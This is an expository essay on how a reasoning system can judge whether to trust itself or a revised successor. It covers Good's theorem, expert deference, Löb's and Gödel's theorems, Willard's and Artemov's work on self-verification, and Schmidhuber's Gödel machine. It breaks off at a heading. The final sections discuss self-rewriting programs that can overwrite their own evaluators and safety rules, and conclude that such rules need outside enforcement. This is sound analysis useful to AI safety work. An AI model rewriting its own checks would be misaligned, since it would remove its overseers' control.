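Correcting degrees of belief that break the rules of probability can make them more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be. Suppose a system believes a claim to degree 0.7 and its negation to degree 0.5, when the two should add up to 1. If it lowers them to 0.6 and 0.4, its combined Brier score, where lower is better, falls from 0.34 to 0.32 if the claim is true and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it is false. *How permissive is rationality?* describes a general theorem that goes back to Leonard Savage. For any degrees of belief that break the rules, some set that obeys them scores better in every possible case, but no such guaranteed improvement exists for beliefs that already obey the rules. A system can therefore endorse this kind of correction without any view about its own reliability.

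Otherwise it needs information. Suppose the system at 0.7 can consult a source that it takes to be right 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. It expects the source to say "true" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. It would then raise its belief to 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95. The source will say "false" with probability 0.34, and the system would then lower its belief to 0.07/0.34, or about 0.21. Averaging over the two answers, the expected score is

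0.66 × (0.955 × 0.045) + 0.34 × (0.206 × 0.794) ≈ 0.084.

The table compares this with the alternatives, all from the system's point of view before it has asked.

| What the system does | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Keeps its belief at 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Moves to 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Moves to 1 | 0.30 |
| Believes the source's answer with certainty | 0.10 |
| Believes the source's answer to degree 0.9 | 0.09 |
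| Combines the answer with its own 0.7 | 0.084 |

Even if the system discards its own opinion and copies the source, it expects to do much better than by keeping 0.7, so it can rate another method above itself. This is compatible with immodesty, which compares the system's belief with other fixed beliefs. A fixed belief such as 0.8 is the same whether the claim is true or false, whereas the system expects the source's probability to be high mostly when the claim is true and low mostly when it is false.

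A revised method M′ can be the source. A system using its present method M may be unable to predict how M′ will answer a question, but still have reason to think the answer will probably be right. This uncertainty is hard to model because a program's output follows mathematically from its code and input, so a system that obeyed the rules of probability perfectly would already know the output. Real systems don't, and logical induction is one attempt to describe sensible beliefs about mathematical facts that nobody has worked out yet.

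Consulting M′ is also different from replacing M with it. Suppose the source is right only 60% of the time. If the system combines the source's answer with its own 0.7, its expected score still improves slightly, from 0.21 to 0.203. If it drops its own estimate and adopts the source's answer with 0.6 confidence, its expected score gets worse, rising to 0.24. A gate that decides on replacement must therefore check that M′ is better than M, whereas consultation only requires M′ to add information.

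### Good's theorem

The calculation for the 90% source is one case of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. He showed that an agent who can look at free evidence before choosing an act never lowers its expected utility by looking, and raises it if the evidence might change which act is best. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931 and in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

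Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short proof. Let g(k, j) be the probability of seeing result k multiplied by the expected utility of act j given that result. The two options are then worth:

- choosing now: max<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> g(k, j)
- looking first: Σ<sub>k</sub> max<sub>j</sub> g(k, j)

An agent who looks first can pick a different act for each result, or the same one every time, so it can't expect to do worse than an agent who must pick one act for all the possible results now. Suppose the system gets 10 points for a right yes-or-no answer. If its degree of belief in the claim is 0.7, it expects 7 points, and after consulting the 90% source it expects 9. Consulting a 60% source would leave its expected score at 7, because it would still think the claim more likely true than false after hearing "false". The Brier figures fit the theorem if the "act" is choosing which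 degree of belief to report.

Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proves that the result also holds for uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of a cloth by candlelight that leaves the agent thinking the cloth is probably green. Skyrms also allows the agent to learn just by thinking, as long as it regards the thinking as a way of learning. Roughly, this means that if the agent found out now that its later probability for a claim would be 0.9, its current probability would become 0.9. This condition is a version of the reflection principle associated with Bas van Fraassen.

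Skyrms also lists the assumptions of the original proof. The evidence must cost nothing, and gathering it must not affect what is being investigated, as it does in a film he recalls where Costello lights a match to make sure it is dry. The agent must also be certain that it will update correctly on the evidence and then choose the best act. Skyrms's counterexample is a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. The assumption of certainty is the hardest to grant for a system that revises how it reasons, because the revision may change its updating rule.

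Finally, Good's proof assumes Savage's decision theory, in which an act and the state of the world together determine what happens. The theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act by how good it would be to learn that one had chosen it. In Newcomb's problem, a tester predicts whether someone will take only an opaque box, or both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. She has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she predicted that they would take it alone. If her predictions are right 90% of the time, taking only the opaque box has an evidential value of $900,000, so an evidential agent takes only that box. Suppose she now offers to let the agent look inside the opaque box before choosing, and her predictions are just as good for people who accept. The agent knows that after looking it would take both boxes, whatever it saw, and that people who take both usually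 find the opaque box empty. Looking therefore has an evidential value of only $101,000, so the agent turns down free evidence.

### Modest experts and Total Trust

So far the source has had a known error rate, but M′ will have its own degrees of belief and may be unsure whether they are the right ones. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call an expert with this kind of uncertainty "modest", where an "expert" can be a person, a body of evidence or anything else whose opinions one might adopt.

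In one of their examples, the evidence is ambiguous between two possibilities, a and b. The right confidence in a is 70% if a is the case and 40% if b is. Suppose a is the case and an expert responds correctly, with 70% confidence in a. It gives b a 30% chance, so it is 30% confident that its own confidence is wrong. This modesty is compatible with Lewis's immodesty, because the expert still expects a lower squared error from 70% confidence (0.21) than from 40% (0.30), and so has no reason to switch.

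The usual rule for deferring to an expert is to adopt its opinions after learning them. This rule fails when the expert is modest. Anyone who learns that the right confidence in a is 70% can work out that a is true, and should then be certain of it. A common fix is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning the same thing. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too permissive, because it allows deference to an expert who is always 80% confident of whichever possibility is false.

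They propose a practical standard instead. One defers to an expert if, for every possible decision, one expects to do at least as well by letting the expert's opinions settle it as by using one's own. Their main result is that this holds exactly when a principle they call Total Trust does:

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t.

Total Trust requires that when the system learns the expert's estimate of something is at least a certain value, its own estimate should become at least that value too. Part of the proof is easy to follow. Suppose Total Trust fails, so that after learning that the expert's estimate of X is at least 10, the system's own estimate is only 8. Now suppose there is a choice between receiving X and receiving a fixed sum just under 10. The expert will take X exactly when its estimate is at least 10, and the system expects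 X to be worth only 8 in those cases. The system therefore expects to do better by taking the fixed sum every time than by letting the expert choose.

A modest expert can pass this test. Suppose a system is undecided between a and b, and knows that the expert is 90% confident in a if a is true and 80% confident in b if b is true. The expert is closer to the truth either way, and the system expects the expert's Brier score to be 0.025 and its own to be 0.25. Total Trust also explains why the move from 0.7 to 0.8 looked bad. If the system knows in advance that M′ will believe a claim to degree 0.8 or more, it learns nothing when it is told so and stays at 0.7, which violates the principle. So a system can't fully trust a revision if it can predict which way the revision will shift a belief.

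A better expected Brier score is not enough for Total Trust. In another example from Dorst and colleagues, a system is 40% confident in a claim. It thinks there is an even chance that the expert will be 90% confident, in which case the claim has an 80% chance of being true. Otherwise the expert will be 40% confident and the claim will be false. The system expects a better score from the expert (0.165) than from itself (0.24). But suppose a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true is on sale for 0.85. The expert will buy it whenever it is 90% confident, and the system expects this to lose money. A gate that compared only Brier scores could accept an overconfident successor that then made some worse decisions than the old method would have.

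Trusting the expert on every yes-or-no question, including conditional ones, is also not enough. Dorst and colleagues used a computer to find a case with three possibilities in which a system trusts the expert on all such questions but expects to lose 0.26 on a bet that the expert is sure to accept. Total Trust therefore covers quantities as well as claims. It is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate on every strictly proper score for estimates.

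This is a lot to ask of a revision, which may be better at arithmetic but not at law. For a single quantity, such as next week's rainfall, the equivalence between trust and expected accuracy still holds. Dorst and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that trusting an expert on a limited question is also equivalent to wanting the expert to make every decision that depends on that question.

### What the expectation rests on

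The figure of 0.084 depends on the system's belief that the source was 90% accurate, which the calculation does not test. Suppose claims like this one are true 70% of the time, but the source answers at random. The system will still move to 0.95 or 0.21 after each answer, and its average score will be 0.364, much worse than if it had never asked. With the same updating rule, the system breaks even only if the source is right about 72% of the time.

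A second system, also at 0.7, might think the same source is wrong 90% of the time. It would treat "true" as evidence that the claim is false, and it too would expect a score of 0.084. If the source is in fact right 90% of the time, the first system will get the 0.084 it expected and the second will get 0.645. Both systems are coherent and immodest, and both use Good's theorem correctly. The same could happen with two systems that held opposite beliefs about a revision.

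A few questions with known answers would help the second system, provided it wasn't already certain that the source was usually wrong. Suppose it had assigned a 1% chance to the source being right 90% of the time, and a 99% chance to it being wrong 90% of the time. Each answer it confirmed as correct would multiply the odds in the source's favour by nine, so after three in a row it would be 88% confident that the source was usually right. If it had been certain that the source was wrong 90% of the time, no number of correct answers would have changed its estimate.

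## Proving one's own soundness

A system that expects to learn from a source, or from a revision of its own methods, may be wrong about how accurate that source or revision is. Gödel and Martin Löb showed that a consistent theory T with ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own soundness (□P → P for every statement P), or even its own consistency. A theory that could prove its own soundness would apparently have no need to estimate how reliable it is, because whatever follows from true axioms is true.

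### Gödel's theorem and Löb's theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to a theory T if a program can list its axioms and T contains enough arithmetic to prove basic facts about its own proofs. If such a theory is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem is more general. If T proves "if T proves P, then P" for some statement P, then T proves P. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The statement "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" seems to express only confidence in PA's proofs, yet PA can prove it only if PA can prove the conjecture itself.

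The theorem grew out of a question that Leon Henkin asked. Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin wanted to know about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability. *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (2026) recounts that Georg Kreisel got different answers from different ways of writing "provable" as a formula, and that Löb then isolated natural conditions under which H is provable. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) lists the conditions in their modern form:

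- Necessitation: if T proves P, then T proves □P.
- Distribution: T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- Provability of provability: T proves □P → □□P.

Necessitation holds because a proof is a finite list, which T can check by calculation. Distribution holds because joining a proof of P → Q to a proof of P and adding Q as the last line gives a proof of Q. Provability of provability requires T itself to prove that necessitation holds. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) shows that Löb's theorem still holds under a weaker version of this last condition.

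The conditions matter because the theorems fail for some odd definitions of "provable". J. Barkley Rosser's definition counts a proof of P only if there is no shorter proof of not-P. PA has a very short proof that 0 ≠ 1, so a proof of 0 = 1 would count only if it were at least as short. PA can check the finitely many candidates and confirm that none of them proves 0 = 1. It therefore proves that 0 = 1 is not "provable" in Rosser's sense. If PA is consistent, Rosser's definition picks out exactly the same theorems as the ordinary one, but it must fail at least one of the conditions above.

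### The proof of Löb's theorem

The proof uses a technique of Gödel's for constructing sentences that refer to their own provability. Given any statement P, it yields a sentence L such that T proves

L ↔ (□L → P).

In other words, L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) proves the theorem from this sentence. Written out in full, T proves each of the following:

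1. L → (□L → P), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □(L → (□L → P)), by necessitation.
3. □L → □(□L → P), by distribution.
4. □L → (□□L → □P), by distribution again.
5. □L → □□L, by provability of provability.
6. □L → □P, from 4 and 5.

These steps hold for any P. Now suppose that T also proves □P → P. Then T proves:

7. □L → P, from 6 and the new assumption.
8. L, because L is equivalent to line 7.
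9. □L, by necessitation.
10. P, from 7 and 9.

Gödel's second theorem follows by taking P to be ⊥, the falsehood 0 = 1, because □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to Con(T). If T proved Con(T), then by line 10 it would also prove 0 = 1, so T would be inconsistent.

The same choice of P shows that a theory that proves □P → P for every P is inconsistent. It proves "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1, and from there it can prove anything. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes Löb's result as showing that a consistent system can prove its soundness only for propositions that it can prove. Proving soundness for those propositions is useless, because the system can already prove the propositions themselves.

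### What the theorems leave open

A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is sound. For example, ZF, the usual axioms of set theory, proves that every theorem of PA is true of the whole numbers. This proof will not reassure someone who doubts PA, since ZF assumes much more. The theorems are an obstacle mainly when a theory has to prove the soundness of itself or of a theory at least as strong, which is the usual position of a system considering a more capable successor.

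PA can also prove that parts of itself are consistent. It has infinitely many axioms, because induction supplies one for each property that a formula can express. Mostowski's reflexivity theorem, an example in *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025), states that for each finite set of these axioms, PA proves that the set is consistent. PA therefore proves that its first ten axioms are consistent, that its first eleven are, and so on. But it can't prove the single statement "for every n, the first n axioms are consistent", because any proof in PA uses only finitely many axioms, and so Con(PA) would follow from that statement.

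For any particular number n and statement P, PA also proves "if n is the code of a proof of P, then P". If n is such a code, PA can prove P by following the proof. If it isn't, PA can prove that it isn't, and the conditional follows because its first half is false. The difficulty arises only when the first half is "there is a proof of P", because PA then has no particular proof to check.

Finally, the theorems limit what T can derive but not what anyone may reasonably believe. Most mathematicians, for example, believe that PA is consistent without relying on a proof in PA. A system could likewise accept its own soundness based on experience, or adopt it as a further axiom.

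### What a proof of one's own consistency would be worth

Even if T could prove its own consistency, the proof would be poor evidence that T is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. Reid similarly argued that a man's own word cannot settle whether he is honest.

A test that accepted only theories that prove their own consistency would, among theories that meet the conditions of Gödel's theorem, accept every inconsistent one and reject every consistent one. A theory's failure to prove its own consistency therefore doesn't count against it. A theory that proves its own inconsistency may also still be consistent, as PA + ¬Con(PA) is.

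### Willard's self-verifying theories

The computer scientist Dan Willard spent decades looking for theories weak enough to escape Gödel's theorem but strong enough to be useful. In *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018), he calls a theory self-justifying under a given notion of proof if it is consistent and proves its own consistency.

It is easy to write an axiom asserting that the theory containing it is consistent. The axiom reads, roughly, "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this one", and Gödel's technique for self-reference makes such a sentence possible. But adding it to PA would produce a theory that proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, that theory would be inconsistent, so the axiom would be false. Willard found theories that stay consistent when such an axiom is added.

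His best-known theories drop the assumption that multiplication is total, meaning that every pair of numbers has a product. They still define multiplication as a relation between three numbers, using division. For positive numbers, z is the product of x and y if, rounding down, z ÷ x is y and (z − 1) ÷ x is less than y. So 12 is the product of 3 and 4, because 12 ÷ 3 = 4 and 11 ÷ 3 rounds down to 3. The theories can prove that if z is the product of x and y, it is also the product of y and x, but they can't prove that such a z always exists.

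This restricts how quickly the theory can reach large numbers. Doubling 2 ten times gives 2,048, whereas squaring it ten times gives 2<sup>1024</sup>, a 309-digit number. This matters because proofs are coded as large numbers. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, note that under a standard coding, the code for two joined strings of symbols grows about as fast as the product of their codes. A theory that can't prove that products exist may therefore be unable to prove that any two proofs can be combined into a longer one, although arguments about provability normally assume that they can.

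Giving up multiplication is not enough by itself, so the theories also use a different notion of proof, the semantic tableau. To prove a statement, one assumes its negation and breaks it into simpler parts, splitting into branches wherever there are alternatives. The proof is finished when every branch contains both a statement and its negation. Tableaux prove the same theorems as ordinary proofs, but they have no modus ponens, so one can't prove a lemma once and then cite it. Willard points out that this can make proofs exponentially longer.

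Since these theories are consistent and prove their own consistency, at least one of the conditions for Löb's theorem must fail for them. The most likely one is distribution, because it states that modus ponens always works.

*On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (Willard, 2013) describes the narrow conditions under which such theories are possible. The negative results in the table draw on work by Pudlák, Solovay, Nelson, Wilkie and Paris, and by Adamowicz and Zbierski.

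| What the theory proves is always possible | Notion of proof | Can it verify its own consistency? |
|---|---|---|
| Not even adding 1 | Ordinary | Many such theories can |
| Adding 1 | Ordinary | No natural theory can |
| Adding any two numbers | Tableau | Some can |
| Multiplying any two numbers | Tableau | Most cannot |

Willard also found theories that keep multiplication by using a notion of proof associated with Jacques Herbrand, but this kind of proof can be exponentially less efficient than tableaux.

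Despite their restrictions, the tableau theories can prove a lot of mathematics. Willard starts from a theory A, such as PA, and adds the axiom "if A proves Φ, then Φ" for each statement Φ of the form "every number has property P", where a program can check P for any given number. Goldbach's conjecture has this form. The new theory therefore proves every statement of this form that A proves, apart from small changes in notation. It can also prove that products exist for all numbers below 2<sup>k</sup>, for any fixed k. Willard argues that this is enough for most engineering, and he has a point, since k can be so large that few practical problems involve bigger numbers.

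The self-verification itself is less impressive, because the theory's consistency is one of its axioms. Willard says his aim was a theory "comfortable with a built-in internal assumption about its own consistency". The evidence for this assumption is a separate theorem of his, which shows that the new theory is consistent if all of A's axioms are true. Someone who starts from PA is therefore relying on the truth of PA. One of the added axioms, the one in which Φ is 0 = 1, already amounts to assuming that PA is consistent.

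### Artemov's selector proofs

The logician Sergei Artemov leaves PA as it is and changes what it has to prove. In the 1920s David Hilbert had hoped to show by elementary means that mathematics never leads to a contradiction, and most logicians think that Gödel's second theorem ended this hope in its original form. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, argues that Hilbert understood consistency as a series of statements, one for each derivation:

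- 0 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1.
- 1 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1.
- 2 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1, and so on.

If PA is consistent, it can prove each statement in the series by calculation. But nobody can carry out infinitely many calculations, so Artemov asks for a finite proof that covers the series. Its first part, the selector, is a program s that takes a number n and produces a PA proof of the nth statement. Its second part, the verifier, is a single PA proof that the selector always succeeds.

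He gives an easy example, which the computer scientist Moshe Vardi had put to him as a puzzle. Start with PA, add Con(PA) as an axiom, then add the consistency of the resulting theory, and so on. Let PA<sup>ω</sup> be the theory with all these axioms. Any proof D in PA<sup>ω</sup> is finite, so it uses axioms only up to some stage n. The consistency of the stage-n theory is an axiom of PA<sup>ω</sup>, and it implies that D is not a proof of 0 = 1. A simple program can turn any D into this short argument. But PA<sup>ω</sup> still doesn't prove Con(PA<sup>ω</sup>), by Gödel's theorem.

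PA has no such ready-made axioms, so its selector has to do more work. The natural argument would be that every line of a proof is true, whereas 0 = 1 is false. PA can't express this in general, because Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical statements. It can, however, define truth for statements up to any fixed level of complexity. Given a proof D, the selector therefore does the following:

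1. It finds a level n that covers every formula in D.
2. It writes down the definition of truth for statements up to level n.
3. It constructs a PA proof that the axioms used in D are true in this sense, and that each step of D preserves truth.
4. It adds a PA proof that 0 = 1 is not true in this sense, and concludes that 0 = 1 does not occur in D.

The procedure is simple enough for PA to prove that it works for every D. PA thus proves

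∀x [s(x) is a proof that x is not a proof of 0 = 1],

whereas Con(PA) is the statement

∀x [x is not a proof of 0 = 1].

To derive the second statement from the first, PA would need to prove that whatever it proves in this way is true. It can take this step for any particular number, but not for all numbers at once.

The same gap exists for many other results. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) gives the example of Goodstein sequences, which usually grow enormously before they fall to zero. PA has a selector proof that every such sequence reaches zero, but it can't prove the single statement that they all do.

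### Is the series the right notion of consistency?

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, accepts Gödel's theorem but rejects the usual conclusion that PA cannot establish its own consistency. His argument depends on what "for all x" means in PA. PA's axioms fit the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they also fit structures with additional, infinitely large elements, called nonstandard numbers. Because PA doesn't prove Con(PA), Con(PA) is false in at least one of these structures, where some nonstandard number counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1. No finite derivation corresponds to that number, so Artemov considers it irrelevant to whether PA is consistent. In his view, Con(PA) is a stronger claim than consistency, and its unprovability doesn't show that consistency is unprovable.

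When Artemov first made the proposal, it met resistance on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, thought such constructions had long been known, and compared the argument to an earlier one by Michael Detlefsen that had also left him unconvinced. He objected that Con(PA) is a string of symbols and is not about nonstandard proofs. Artemov (2019), in *Forward*, answered that the string has an exact meaning, and that ignoring it would be like a cargo cult worshipping straw aeroplanes.

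A simpler reply to Artemov is that Con(PA), read as a statement about the ordinary numbers, means that no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1, which is exactly what consistency means. Nonstandard numbers come in only when one asks what PA can prove, and they come in for every general statement of arithmetic. By Artemov's reasoning, "every number is the sum of four squares" would also mean more than it seems to, though nobody minds because PA can prove it. Artemov is right that there are two different things to prove, and that Gödel's theorem excludes only one of them. Whether to call the other "consistency" seems partly a matter of choice.

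For a system assessing whether it can trust itself, the more important question is what a selector proof would establish. *serial discussion*, a set of comments on the proposal, distinguishes "PA proves that n is not a proof of 0 = 1" from "n is not a proof of 0 = 1". Inferring the second from the first requires trusting PA's proofs.

### Every theory passes

A selector that Artemov himself calls "gerrymandered" shows the difficulty more clearly. Given a number x, it checks whether x is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. If it isn't, the selector proves this by calculation. If it is, the theory is inconsistent and can prove anything, so the selector uses the contradiction to "prove" that x is not the code of such a proof. PA can verify that this selector always succeeds, but it would succeed equally well for an inconsistent theory.

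Artemov doesn't accept this as a proof of consistency. He requires a genuine mathematical argument that no derivation ends in a contradiction, and such an argument would fail for an inconsistent theory. Formalising the argument in PA then only shows that it uses no assumptions from outside PA. He adds that the traditional view also needs informal judgement, because someone has to decide that Con(PA) expresses consistency and that Rosser's version does not.

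That is a fair answer to the charge of triviality, but it doesn't help an automatic gate, which checks only the formal part. The selector that uses definitions of truth doesn't help either. Artemov's 2024 paper extends it to every theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA, and the construction doesn't require the theory to be consistent. If someone adds 0 = 1 to PA as an axiom, the selector will still turn every derivation, including the single-line derivation "0 = 1", into a proof that the derivation is free of contradiction.

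Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, discussed a related notion, on which a theory is "Artemov consistent" if it proves, for each n, that n is not a proof of 0 = 1. Every inconsistent theory meets this definition. Artemov objected that he had considered the notion only to reject it, since his own proposal requires an explicit selector and not just the existence of proofs. But Gadsby shows that this distinction makes little difference to what is provable. If the verifying theory proves that each statement in a series has a proof, it can also define a selector that finds the smallest one.

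Gadsby takes no side on whether PA proves its own consistency, but his paper makes clear what selector proofs can do. A theory T has a selector proof that W is consistent exactly when T proves

Con(T) → Con(W).

Aleksandar Ignjatović had noticed a version of this in the 1990s. If W is T itself, the condition becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which is why every theory satisfies it. If W is a different theory, the result is informative but conditional, like Milawa's guarantee that a new checker is sound if the old one is.

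The equivalence also means that a system that reasons in PA can't use a selector proof to approve even the modest revision of adding Con(PA). If PA had a selector proof that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, PA would prove that its own consistency implies the consistency of PA + Con(PA). Since PA + Con(PA) has the consistency of PA as an axiom, it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each pointed out this limit to Artemov in 2019. The system can use selector proofs to approve some weaker additions, such as a "slow" version of the consistency statement that Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov have studied.

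Gadsby proves that nothing is gained by using a selector that produces proofs about the output of another selector. He also identifies which selector proofs Gödel's theorem rules out. If all the proofs that a selector produces use axioms from one finite part of PA, then PA can prove the general statement outright. In the case of consistency, that statement is Con(PA), which PA cannot prove, so any selector proof of PA's consistency must use more and more of the induction axioms as the derivations become more complex.

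In his 2026 paper, Artemov says that these results remove a supposed logical barrier to theorem provers and AI systems that verify themselves. He also thinks that they undercut the argument of J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose that human minds surpass machines because a machine can't establish its own consistency. He describes the selector proof as a finite certificate, so that someone can check one object instead of having to trust infinitely many derivations. But checking the certificate shows only that PA proves a certain statement about the selector, and this is reassuring only to someone who already trusts PA. Artemov acknowledged in 2024 that the value of such a proof "depends on how much trust we invest into T itself". For someone who accepts PA, a selector proof does offer an argument that uses no principles beyond PA.

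### Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

Perhaps a system that already accepts T needs no proof that T is sound. If you accept every axiom and rule of PA, it would be strange to add that some of PA's theorems may be false. Solomon Feferman and others have thought that people who accept a theory are implicitly committed to more than the theory can prove, including its soundness.

Łełyk and Nicolai derive this conclusion from two assumptions that look much weaker:

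- Invariance: if there is an efficient way to turn every proof in one theory into a proof of the same statement in another, then anyone who accepts the second theory has all the commitments of someone who accepts the first.
- Reflection: if a very weak theory can show that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all axioms of a theory, then anyone who accepts that theory is committed to "for all x, A(x)".

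Their argument starts from the fact that T proves "if n is the code of a proof of P, then P" for each particular n. Adding all these statements to T as axioms gives a theory that proves nothing new, so by Invariance it carries the same commitments as T. By Reflection, anyone who accepts the enlarged theory is committed to the general statement "for all x, if x is the code of a proof of P, then P". This is the reflection principle □P → P. The full argument also covers statements about arbitrary numbers, which gives a stronger form called uniform reflection.

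Łełyk and Nicolai show that each assumption, taken separately, is compatible with having no arithmetical commitments beyond what a theory like PA already proves. Together they take a person from "T proves every instance" to "every instance is true", a step that can't be derived in PA. Someone unsure whether T is sound could reasonably hesitate over Reflection, because it requires accepting a generalisation on the grounds that its instances are axioms. They might also be using T only as a tool, without believing everything it proves. The argument is therefore most persuasive to people who accept T because they think it is true, and they presumably already believed it was sound.

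Suppose the system accepts the commitment and adds the reflection principle for T as a new axiom scheme. The result, T₁, proves Con(T), so it is stronger than T. But the new axioms concern only proofs in T, and T₁ can prove things that T cannot. Gödel's theorem applies to T₁ as well, so if T₁ is consistent, it doesn't prove Con(T₁). Adding the reflection principle for T₁ gives T₂, which has the same limitation. Alan Turing and later Feferman studied such progressions, which continue past all the finite stages. One can combine T, T₁, T₂ and the rest into a single theory, as PA<sup>ω</sup> does with consistency statements, and then start again from there. As long as a program can still list the axioms, a consistent theory at any stage cannot prove its own consistency.

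If T is sound, every theory in the progression is sound too. If T is unsound, the first step may reveal it. PA + ¬Con(PA) proves its own inconsistency, so adding its reflection principle, which implies that it is consistent, produces a contradiction. But this doesn't always happen. Let T be PA with the added axiom that ZF is inconsistent. Assuming ZF is consistent, the axiom is false, yet adding the reflection principle for T never leads to a contradiction. A system that started from this theory could keep affirming its own soundness, getting a stronger theory each time, without ever discovering its mistake.

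## Proving that a successor can be trusted

A program that rewrites itself may only have to prove that each rewrite it makes is an improvement, not that its reasoning is sound in general. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine works this way. But if the rewritten program will go on to rewrite itself, the proof has to cover those later rewrites too, which brings back the problem posed by Löb's theorem.

### The Gödel machine

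The machine starts with a program that has two parts. One is a problem solver, which may be quite poor, that deals with the outside world. The other searches for proofs. The goal is to maximise a utility function u, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime, with a penalty for computing time.

The proof searcher works from axioms that describe:

- how the hardware changes from one step to the next
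- which inputs count as reward, and what computing and acting cost
- how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs
- arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings of symbols
- the machine's initial state, including its own code
- the utility function.

A program can contain a complete description of itself without circularity, much as some programs can print their own source code.

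The searcher runs small programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs, because going through all possible proofs in order of length would take far too long. Each technique w has a probability P(w), which is higher for shorter techniques. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique whose probability is at least 2<sup>−i</sup> and gives each one 2<sup>i</sup> × P(w) steps. For example, a technique with a probability of 1/1,024 gets one step in phase 10 and 1,024 steps in phase 20. The whole search takes at most a constant multiple of the time that the right technique w would need alone, but the constant is about 1/P(w). If the right technique has 100 instructions, each chosen from two possibilities, the constant is about 2<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>30</sup>.

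A technique can extend its proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording part of the machine's current state as a fact, so it can't write an invalid proof. It can also put forward a replacement program. The machine switches to the replacement only after finding a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. In simplified form, this is

u(switching to the replacement at time t) > u(continuing with the present program).

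The time t is slightly in the future because checking takes time. If t passes before the check finishes, the machine doesn't switch. If it does switch, the replacement can overwrite almost anything, including the proof searcher.

The proof only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either. Schmidhuber imagines a machine whose initial problem solver needs a very long set-up phase, in an environment where pressing a lever always brings a reward. With simple enough axioms, the machine could quickly prove that it should abandon the set-up and start pressing the lever. If no proof exists, or the machine can't find one in time, it has to pass up the improvement, however large.

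### What the optimality result assumes

If the machine doesn't switch, it will keep searching for better rewrites, so the utility of continuing includes the value of whatever it would find later. If the machine proves that switching now is better than continuing, it has therefore also proved that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal.

This is a weaker claim than it may sound, because the replacement is compared only with what this searcher would have found. If the searcher is too slow to find anything else before the machine's life ends, any replacement even slightly better than the present program counts as globally optimal.

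The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. Schmidhuber argues that if the switch weren't the best choice, the machine couldn't have proved that it was. But consistency isn't enough, since a consistent theory can prove falsehoods. Suppose the axioms state that pressing a lever brings a reward when it does nothing. The axioms may still be consistent, and the machine could prove from them that it should press the lever for as long as it runs. The result therefore holds if the axioms are true, or if "optimal" means optimal according to the axioms. Schmidhuber does present it as relative to the given axioms and utility function, but the designers of a real machine would care whether the switch is actually the best choice.

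### A language model equivalent to a Gödel machine?

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, July 2026) claims that a kind of introspective program is equivalent to the Gödel machine, and proposes it as a model of what a self-improving language model would need. The program contains a description of its own code, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of itself. A theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 guarantees that such programs exist.

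To prove the equivalence, Zhang and colleagues first replace two parts of the program. The new evaluator accepts a change only if the simulation contains a valid proof of Schmidhuber's target theorem, and the new modifier is Schmidhuber's own proof search. They also give the program the same axioms and utility function as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. This makes it a Gödel machine that runs in stages, so it unsurprisingly makes the same rewrites in the same order. The equivalence proof doesn't apply to a program that evaluates changes in any other way, such as by asking a language model to score them.

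Zhang and colleagues don't claim that existing models qualify. They call what current language models do "quasi-introspection" because there is no evidence that a model has complete access to its own workings or the authority to change them. Their optimality result also has the same gap as Schmidhuber's, since it relies on consistency to infer that a proved comparison of utilities is true. Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Statistical Gödel Machine use test results or statistical evidence instead of proof.

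In both designs, the program can rewrite every part of itself, including its evaluator and the text of its axioms. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that a safety rule that has to survive every rewrite needs something outside the program to enforce it.

### The Löbian obstacle

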